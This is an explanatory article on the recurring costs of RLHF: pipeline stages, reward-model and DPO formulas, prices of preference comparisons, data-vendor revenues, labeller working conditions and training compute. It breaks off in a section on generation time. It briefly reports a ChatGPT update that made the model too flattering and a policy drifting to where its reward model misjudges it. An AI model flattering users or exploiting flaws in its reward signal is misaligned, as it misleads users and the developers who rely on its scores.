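# The cost of keeping RLHF up to date: preference data, reward models and repeated fine-tuning in production

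## What is an RLHF pipeline, and which parts recur with every update?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tone, helpfulness and appropriate refusals. Researchers developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then began applying it to language models in 2019. It became widely known through ChatGPT in 2022.

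Developers retrain a model many times while it is in commercial use. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model had gone through five major updates since its launch. An update can require new human judgements, training and tests, so RLHF has running costs on top of its set-up costs. These running costs depend on which steps a developer has to repeat.

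### The steps, from base model to release

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern that later pipelines elaborated. The pipeline starts with a base model, a network trained on web text to predict what comes next. A base model continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (print edition, 2026), shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a list of unrelated events.

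Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model to answer prompts. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to collect comparisons, the basic unit of preference data. The SFT model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each comparison is a labeller's judgement of which of two answers is better. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Their comparison data covered 33,000 prompts and was noisy, with labellers agreeing with each other about 73% of the time.

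A reward model then learns to predict these judgements. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

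where σ is the logistic function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73: about 73 labellers in 100 should choose A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all comparisons. In the example with a difference of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller did choose A, and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a label that contradicts the current scores pulls on them much harder than one that confirms them.

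The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. A score of 2 therefore places an answer above one with a score of 1, but it doesn't show that the answer is good. The reward model is also not very accurate on individual cases. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups.

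With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the language model itself. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation or PPO) changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage consumes prompts, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, but no new human labels. The quantity it maximises is the score minus a penalty:

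$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the model from which training began, normally the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the SFT model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is then 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.5 to 1.2.

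*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of answer that the reward model scores accurately. The second reason matters more for upkeep, because the reward model is accurate only over a limited range, which depends on the answers the labellers saw, and training pushes the policy towards the edge of that range.

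Developers then test the trained model. For InstructGPT, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, and preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of cases. OpenAI also ran public benchmarks for truthfulness, toxicity and ordinary language tasks. Performance fell on some of them, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and OpenAI had to mix some of the original pretraining objective back into the policy training to limit the decline. Because training that improves one ability can weaken another, developers need to repeat the tests after each training run. In a May 2025 account of a ChatGPT update that had made the model too flattering, OpenAI said it checks each candidate model for safety, behaviour and helpfulness before release.

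### DPO, the variant without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from comparisons to a trained policy in one stage. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the penalised objective above has a known best solution. For any reward r, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum cheaply. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

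$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

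with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Training on it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

DPO therefore does not need a reward model or repeated generation of answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that it matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, using small models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Lecture 1* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance with far less effort. He thinks reinforcement learning generally produces better quality, though he calls the evidence mixed.

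DPO still needs a fixed set of comparisons to learn from, and the answers in that set should ideally come from the reference model. When a developer uses someone else's comparisons and has no access to the model that generated the answers, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

### How a comparison goes stale

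A stored comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better one. Changes to the policy and to the developer's rules both make the comparison less valuable, but they affect different parts of it.

As training changes the policy, it begins to write answers unlike those the labellers saw. The old labels are still correct about the old answers, but the reward model now has to score text unlike its training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, treat this as the problem that repeated collection is meant to solve, because new comparisons between the latest policy's answers add text of that kind to the reward model's training data.

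Practitioners prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model being trained. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, that they use the term loosely for data from the current family of models. He also admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. He infers this need partly from technical reports on early Claude models and Llama 2, whose developers found it useful to run several stages of RLHF.

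The other change is to the developer's written rules for what the model should refuse, allow and say. Such a change can make a label wrong even if the answers are exactly what the model would still write today. Suppose a labeller preferred a full answer about medicine doses to a cautious one that refers the user to a pharmacist, and the developer then decides that such questions need the referral. Training a reward model on the stored label would now push it towards the wrong answer, however recent the label is.

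This happened on a small scale during the InstructGPT project. Labellers initially marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class. They also told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a refusal that lost under one ordering could win under the other. Labels can also shift when the instructions stay the same. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists drift in people's preferences, both during and after labelling, among the ways RLHF's assumptions fail.

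A single update can change both the policy and the rule. Which one changed affects the budget, because a changed policy requires new answers as well as new labels, while a changed rule may require only new labels on stored answers.

### What a developer repeats, and when

A round is one cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model, training the policy and testing the result. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the collection and training steps "can be iterated continuously", although most of their comparisons came from SFT models and few from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues give an algorithm for the cycle. The latest policy produces two answers to each prompt, a judge labels them, a new reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against that reward model. In their experiments, a larger reward model replaces human judges. Each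 round trains its new reward model from the same initial checkpoint.

| Work | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Labelling interface, training code, testing tools | Once, then maintenance |
| Instructions for labellers | Once, then whenever the written rules change |
| Comparisons | Every round |
| Reward model | Every round; DPO omits it |
| Policy training | Every round |
| Tests and release checks | Every round |
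| SFT on a new base model | When the developer replaces the base model, with a full round after it |

A team has to finish the one-time work before the recurring work starts. Data vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and a typical contract might run for six weeks. According to Lambert, a team needs its training infrastructure and evaluation tools in place when the first batch arrives, because it has to train on early batches to learn what to ask for in later ones. Comparisons that do not fit an existing pipeline often go stale before anyone uses them. Even a well-prepared team should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

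Replacing the base model means repeating almost every step. The new model needs its own SFT, and its answers differ from its predecessor's, so the old reward model was not trained on them. The example answers for SFT are easier to reuse. As Lambert points out, developers apply them directly to a base model, which learns by imitating them rather than by comparing its own answers, so the preference for on-policy data does not apply. New written rules can still make some of these examples wrong.

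Running several rounds of training on one base model can improve its performance. The RLHF Book cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, with pretraining mostly unchanged. Llama 2 went through five documented RLHF steps. By 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude were going through many rounds of training, but their developers have not published the details.

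### RLHF in 2026

Post-training, which covers all the training a model gets after the main pretraining, no longer consists mainly of RLHF. It also includes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether code passes a test or a number is correct, replaces the reward model. Much of the preference data now comes from AI feedback, meaning judgements made by a model. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The 2025 recipe for DeepSeek R1 used reinforcement learning mostly on reasoning problems and added preference reward models at the end to refine the result. Commercial systems combine several signals. OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the responses, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's published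 rules, and said that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Lambert thinks that human preferences "haven't gone away", but that methods for using them now change far more slowly than the rest of the field.

Frontier laboratories do not publish how much of their data still comes from people. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. In his lecture he says "very few" instead of none, and in both places he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the closest example. Closed developers disclose even less. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but outsiders cannot check whether the labels followed it or whether the trained model reflects the labels. Estimates of what a round costs a frontier laboratory therefore rely on open models, a few technical reports from 2022 to 2024, and what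 people who have bought such data are willing to say.

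## What does human preference data cost?

Few prices for preference comparisons are public. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) examined training-data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found a fragmented market with five pricing methods, ranging from per-unit licensing to work commissioned for one buyer. Comparisons for RLHF tend to be commissioned because a developer wants judgements on its own model's latest answers, which vendors can't collect in advance.

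The closest thing to a price list is a quotation from Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, which Lambert obtained in 2024 and discussed in *Futures of the data foundry business model* in his newsletter, Interconnects. The unit price was fairly low for basic instruction examples, in which a contractor writes an answer to a prompt, and extremely high for a scientific report. Lambert could not tell whether a unit meant a whole conversation or a single response, which makes a fivefold difference to the price per response in a conversation with five responses. He linked these prices to the $10 million or more that developers were spending on data to fine-tune a model.

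At the low end, Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Scale's self-service rate for image labelling at 2 cents per image and 6 cents per annotation. At the high end, Zhu and Kang assume $100 for one expert-made training example in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Comparing two texts is a different job from either, so its price is easier to estimate from its parts.

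### The parts of the price

A labeller has to read the prompt and two answers, then decide which answer is better. Reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, so five minutes is a fair assumption for the whole comparison on an everyday question. Specialist comparisons take longer because a programmer may need to run both pieces of code, and a lawyer may need to look up the cases each answer cites.

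Labelling also takes longer when the labeller has to write the prompt or talk with the model first. Lambert notes that developers normally ask for a preference only at the end of a conversation, although some ask at every turn, which gives several comparisons per conversation. He also mentions the unsettled question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. People may favour an answer that flatters their own views. If a second person judges instead, the developer has to pay them to read the conversation, and conversations of several turns become impractical because each turn has to wait for the judge.

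Hourly pay depends on who does the judging. Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals such as lawyers and doctors, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day, but we can't calculate an hourly rate from it because many contractors work irregular hours.

The vendor then adds its margin. Gross margin is the share of the customer's payment left after direct costs, which here are mainly contractors' pay. Mercor's was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news outlet The Information. Sacra estimates Scale's at more than 50%. Innodata, a publicly traded vendor, reported an adjusted gross margin of 47% for the first quarter of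 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*. For every dollar of direct cost, a customer pays $1.50 if the margin is one third and $2 if it is one half.

Quality checks cost money too. A vendor can have a reviewer re-read a sample of the work, or mix in questions whose answers it already knows. Some vendors are automating these checks. Snorkel AI uses AI for most of its quality control, according to Habertürk's *Snorkel AI, 3,5 milyar dolar değerlemeyle 350 milyon dolar yatırım aldı*.

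The buyer can also pay several people to label the same pair. We can roughly estimate how much this helps from the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers. Suppose one answer in every pair is better and each labeller picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1−p)², so 73% agreement means p is about 0.84. The majority of three such labellers is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p), or about 93%. Tripling the labelling cost therefore reduces the error rate from 16% to 7%.

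The same money would buy three times as many pairs with one label each. That may be the better choice for training a reward model, which can average out some of the noise across many labels. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where every wrong label distorts the score. They don't correct mistakes that labellers share, because three people with the same bias will agree on the same wrong answer. Lambert lists several such biases, including favouring longer answers and certain kinds of formatting.

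Together these parts give the unit price u:

$$u = \frac{\frac{t}{60} \times w \times k \times (1+q)}{1-m}$$

Here t is the number of minutes per label, w the hourly pay, k the number of labels per comparison, q the cost of quality checks as a share of labelling pay, and m the vendor's gross margin. The next table uses one label per comparison, quality checks that add 20% to labelling pay, and a gross margin of one third. The minutes and hourly pay are assumptions chosen to show how the variables combine.

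| Labeller | Minutes (assumed) | Hourly pay (assumed) | Pay per comparison | With checks | Price to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rater | 5 | $20 | $1.67 | $2 | $3 |
| Programmer | 20 | $60 | $20 | $24 | $36 |
| Doctor or lawyer | 30 | $100 | $50 | $60 | $90 |

On these assumptions, a doctor's comparison costs 30 times as much as a general rater's, because the doctor is paid five times as much per hour and takes six times as long. A 50% margin would raise the three prices to $4, $48 and $120.

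Having labellers rank several answers at once can lower the price per comparison. A labeller who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons, as in the InstructGPT project. If the developer paid $36 for the ranking, each comparison would cost $1. But those 36 comparisons involve only nine answers and one person's view of them, so they contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled such comparisons into the training data as if they were unrelated.

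### How a developer buys comparisons

Lambert compares buying from data vendors to buying NVIDIA's newest chips, because supply is short and personal connections matter. A vendor's capacity depends on how many suitable people it can find and organise. It tends to first serve customers with the largest budgets and new customers that are well known or might spend a lot later, so a small team may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so a developer that budgets from the price of a trial may underestimate the cost of renewing its data regularly.

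Lambert knows of vendors that delivered the promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data, which may help explain why so little human preference data is open.

The buyer and vendor next agree on instructions for the labellers, which are long documents that set priorities and deal with corner cases. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so customers have to book people for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. A developer whose model is late can't always postpone the labelling, because the vendor may have assigned those people to another customer after the booked period. If a developer suddenly needs expert comparisons, it could therefore wait weeks for them, even if it has the money.

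The weekly batches start small while the team calibrates the instructions, then grow. The team hopes its model will improve by week four or five. That did not happen when Lambert was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. His team was buying human preference data for the first time and wasn't ready to use it to improve evaluation results. In the last weeks, it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

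During these weeks, the developer also has to pay to keep a model running for labellers and staff available to work on each batch. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never contributes to a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost of the business.

### The cost of a usable comparison

Since a developer throws some of the data away, the unit price understates the cost of what it keeps:

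$$\text{data cost} = \frac{\text{usable comparisons} \times \text{unit price}}{1 - \text{share discarded}}$$

The share discarded depends on the delivery schedule. Suppose six weekly batches contain 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25% of the order, and the developer discards 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10% of them, respectively. These figures are assumptions that follow the pattern Lambert describes. The developer then loses 20% of the order. With the same discard rates but equal batches, the developer would lose about 27%, so it makes sense to keep the early batches small.

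Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract. With a loss of 20% and the assumed prices from above, it would buy the following:

| Assumed unit price | Comparisons delivered | Usable comparisons | Cost of each usable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 (general rater) | 167,000 | 133,000 | $3.75 |
| $36 (programmer) | 13,900 | 11,100 | $45 |
| $90 (doctor or lawyer) | 5,600 | 4,400 | $112.50 |

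A budget of $500,000 would buy about four usable comparisons for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts at the general rater's price, but only one comparison each for less than a seventh of them at the doctor's price.

An unprepared team gets much less. Suppose its training code doesn't work until week five, and by then the team has abandoned the model that produced the first four batches. Only the last two batches are useful. They contain half the order, and the team keeps 90% of those comparisons. The vendor still charges $3 per comparison, but the contract now provides 75,000 usable comparisons instead of 133,000. Each usable comparison therefore costs $6.67, 78% more than it would have without the delay.

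The same formula gives a rough figure for Llama 2, for which Meta reported more than a million comparisons. Its labellers wrote their own prompts, so ten minutes per comparison may be more realistic than five. At $20 an hour, with the same assumed checks and margin, each comparison costs $6. If Meta kept a million comparisons after discarding 20% of those it bought, the data cost $7.5 million, or $3.75 million at five minutes per comparison. If the reported million includes discarded data, the totals fall to $6 million and $3 million. All these totals depend on the assumed prices, because Meta reported the number of comparisons but not what it paid for them.

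Lambert says Meta collected the Llama 2 data in 14 stages. Dividing the first two estimates by 14 gives roughly $270,000 to $540,000 per stage, which is close to the value of his smaller contract. A large developer could pay that for every update. Renewing a million expert comparisons would be much harder to afford, because at the assumed $90 each they would cost $112.5 million, including the extra comparisons that get discarded.

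### What the vendors' revenues cover

Vendor revenues provide a check on costs from the seller's side, but reported figures measure different things. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money that goes to contractors. Net revenue, as vendors and journalists use the term, is what remains after contractors' pay. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period, often a single month, up to a year, so for a fast-growing company it can be far higher than revenue over an actual year.

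Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its main customers. According to 茄子, it pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which leaves roughly $205 million from those six months.

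By June, Mercor's gross run rate had reached $2 billion. Doubling its first-half revenue gives only $1.23 billion, because most of the growth came late in the period. The June figure is more consistent with Mercor's payments to contractors. At $4 million a day, these come to about $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of $2 billion, slightly above the 60–70% that contractors receive according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

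Handshake, a job site for students that now also sells training data, has grown almost as fast. Its AI business had a gross run rate of about $550 million in January 2026 and close to $1 billion by April, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*. At the end of August its chief executive still put it at about $1 billion, some $300 million of it net, according to Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026). A smaller rival, Micro1, went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a TechCrunch report.

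| Vendor | Gross figure | Type and date | Left after contractors' pay or direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Revenue, first half of 2026 | About one third |
| Mercor | $2 billion | Run rate, June 2026 | 30–40% |
| Handshake (AI business) | About $1 billion | Annual revenue, August 2026 | About $300 million |
| Micro1 | $500 million | Run rate, August 2026 | $150–200 million |
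| Snorkel AI | $350 million | Run rate, September 2026 | No figure |
| Innodata | $90 million | Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 47% (adjusted) |
| Scale AI | About $870 million | Revenue, 2024 | More than 50% (estimate) |

Scale expected its revenue to more than double to $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. Surge AI, another large vendor, specialises in RLHF and expert preference data, but it is a private company and the table has no comparable figure for it.

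The run rates of Mercor, Handshake, Micro1 and Snorkel add up to nearly $3.9 billion a year. Preference comparisons account for only part of that, and nobody outside these companies knows how much. In 2024 Lambert divided vendors' human data into instructions, preferences and evaluations. He observed that the leading developers were buying fewer instructions but still needed preferences and evaluations. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama, said at the time that he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF instead of instructions.

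Developers buy a different mix in 2026. Handshake's contractors recreate a professional's working environment, with its files, software and tools, and design tasks with criteria for checking the result. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Snorkel sells finished datasets and environments, and says it charges for these rather than for labour. A vendor's revenue can therefore include work that involves no comparison of answers, such as a day a petroleum engineer spends building a task.

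Vendor revenue is therefore an upper limit on these vendors' sales of preference data. Developers' total spending on comparisons could exceed it, because some also employ their own raters. Google was already moving this work in-house in 2024, according to Lambert.

Micro1 sells some datasets to several customers, at gross margins of 80–90%. A vendor could in principle resell general comparisons too, but comparisons of the latest answers from one developer's model are worth much less to anyone else, so the customer who orders them has to pay the whole cost.

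### Does labelling cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024, but their method doesn't show that human judgement, in the form of RLHF labels, was the main expense in developing a model.

One analysis added up the estimated 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. It then divided the total by the reported computing costs of the final training runs for six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The analysis acknowledges that this leaves out spending on computing infrastructure and the research that precedes a final run.

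The two totals cover different things. The labelling figure includes a full year of sales to every customer for every kind of data, including evaluation data, data for other models and possibly image labels, which Scale also sells. The computing figure includes only one run for each of six models. It excludes experiments, failed runs and smaller test models, which also use computing power.

The published ratio of labelling cost to computing cost, 3.1, assumes that all the vendor revenue paid for data for the six models and that their final runs were their only computing cost. Let f be the share of revenue that paid for their data, and let c be their total computing cost divided by the cost of their final runs. The corrected ratio is 3.1 × f / c. If half the revenue paid for their data and research tripled their computing cost, the ratio would be 3.1 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.5, so labelling would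 cost half as much as computing. Even if all the revenue paid for their data, the two costs would be equal once total computing cost reached 3.1 times the cost of the final runs. The values of f and c in these examples are also assumptions. Whatever the ratio, only part of the labelling cost would be for comparisons.

Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth has a similar weakness. They calculate that labelling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the rise in labelling costs largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. But Mercor's annualised revenue was only $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million a year later, according to Sacra, which is too small to multiply a total that includes Scale's $870 million by 88. The factor probably reflects an average of the companies' growth rates, which a very small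 company can dominate if it grows quickly.

Zhu and Kang's two case studies compare data and computing costs for individual models, which avoids the mismatch between totals. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. At $100 per sample, human-made data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. They value those examples at about $60,000, 167 times the cost of the computing. They point out that data would still be the larger expense in both cases even if their estimates of its cost were ten times too high.

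But the developers may not have paid people $100 for each sample. MiniMax-M1's developer does not report its labelling costs, so Zhu and Kang estimate what the data would have cost if people had labelled it. The samples are tasks with checkable answers, which are harder to make than comparisons. At the $3 assumed earlier for a general comparison, 140,000 items would cost $420,000, slightly less than the computing. Still, the case studies show that labelling can easily cost more than a short training run when each example needs an expert.

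Lambert took nearly the opposite view in 2024, writing that developers could still regard human data as cheap compared with their spending on GPUs, the chips that train models. He was thinking of a laboratory's larger computing bill, so he and Zhu and Kang may all be right about the quantities they compared. More recently, TechCrunch's report on Micro1 mentioned researchers who think spending on data could one day match spending on computing, which implies that it hasn't yet. For a developer planning an update, the useful comparison is between the cost of new labels and the cost of the fine-tuning and tests that go with them.

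### Pay, working conditions and the quality of labels

Developers can make labels cheaper by allowing less time for each one. Victoria, a contractor given that pseudonym by the Turkish news site bianet, experienced this on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and the platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled. Victoria had been working twenty hours a week, but in her last two weeks she found three hours of paid work in total. She left after a little over two months.

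A buyer might do this to save money. At the prices assumed earlier, cutting a general comparison from five minutes to three reduces its price from $3 to $1.80. With 20% of the data discarded, each usable five-minute comparison costs $3.75, so the faster work remains cheaper until the developer has to discard more than 52% of it. That calculation counts only the bad labels that someone notices. If a hurried labeller picks the longer answer without checking its facts, the comparison looks ordinary and the reward model learns from it.

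Unpaid overruns also give contractors a reason to let a language model do the judging. Lambert warned in 2024 that it was getting harder for buyers to rule out that any of a vendor's data came from a language model. A developer might then pay the price of human feedback for AI feedback, without knowing which model gave it or what biases that model has.

Turnover adds further expense because a new labeller has to learn the instructions and may interpret them differently from the person who left. In Victoria's project, the grading criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, had better managers, but his project ended without notice after two years, and his whole team of 30 lost the work. If Yandex later needed the same kind of judgement, it would have to find those people again or train others. These individual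 accounts describe conditions that give labellers little time to work carefully and little reason to stay, but bianet doesn't measure whether such conditions make labels less accurate.

Legal disputes may raise vendors' costs. In April 2026, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims including that it had misclassified workers as contractors, not paid them while they waited for tasks, and harmed them psychologically by having them evaluate disturbing content. Surge faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification. If vendors have to pay for waiting time, the price of each comparison will rise to cover part of the cost that contractors now bear.

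Mercor's contractors sued the company after a security breach in March exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. The breach also led Meta, a customer, to suspend its work with Mercor indefinitely, which affected Meta's supply of data. A developer in Meta's position has to repeat calibration with a new vendor unless it has a second one that already knows its instructions.

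## What does it cost to retrain, test and release an updated model?

After collecting new preference comparisons, a developer has to train on them, test the new model and move customers onto it. Training on human preferences takes little computing by the standards of 2026. The largest post-training runs that developers have described since 2025 were mainly for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, where reinforcement learning (RL) can use verifiable rewards. In an ordinary RLHF round, paying labellers, testers and engineers can cost far more than the computing.

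### Training the reward model

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment). Suppose a developer trains a reward model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 comparisons, each containing two texts of 700 tokens, counting the prompt. One pass over this data covers 56 million tokens and takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that pretraining and SFT use 15–35% of a chip's peak speed. That peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for NVIDIA's H800. They put the price of a GPU-hour, one chip for one hour, at $1.50 to $3. At 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, training the reward model takes 26 GPU-hours and costs $53. At the earlier estimate of $3.75 per usable comparison from a general rater, the 40,000 comparisons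 would cost $150,000. Even if the developer trained the reward model ten times to find good settings, the computing would cost less than 1% as much as the data.

### Training the policy

Policy training runs in steps, each with its own batch of prompts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generation, policy updates and feedback. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so a fixed budget covers fewer answers or updates.

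Training can involve up to four models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference model for the KL penalty and, with PPO, a value model. The value model, also called a critic, predicts the score an answer will receive while the policy is still writing it. PPO compares the actual score with this prediction to determine whether the answer did better or worse than expected. The value model is often as large as the policy, and the developer has to train it too.

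Training a model takes much more memory than running it. In a common setup, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages, while a frozen model needs only 2. If all four models have 70 billion parameters, the policy and the value model need 1,120 gigabytes each, and the two frozen models need 140 each. The total is 2,520 gigabytes, which requires at least 32 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for the text being processed.

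Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, does without the value model. In the same example, this reduces the memory to 1,400 gigabytes and the minimum to 18 chips. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, gives lower memory use and faster training as the reasons for using it. The policy writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average:

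$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1, so training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. GRPO saves memory but requires more generation, because it needs several answers per prompt. A group whose answers all get the same score provides no training signal.

Developers can sometimes drop the reference model too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can improve results in fields such as mathematics. An automatic check of a mathematical answer stays accurate however far the policy moves. Developers have less reason to drop the penalty in RLHF, because a reward model trained on comparisons becomes less accurate as the policy moves.

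The compute needed to score answers also varies. An automatic check takes almost none. In the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which covers two models for Cantonese, computing the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. An ordinary reward model has to read each answer once. A generative reward model also writes out its judgement, so scoring an answer can take as much compute as generating a short one. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a generative reward model for general tasks, with separate criteria for each prompt.

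### Generation and idle chips

Generating answers usually takes the most time because a model writes one token at a time. *Laminar* (2025) reports that generation takes up to 83.1% of running time in reasoning tasks, and *ReFlow* (2026) reports around 80%.

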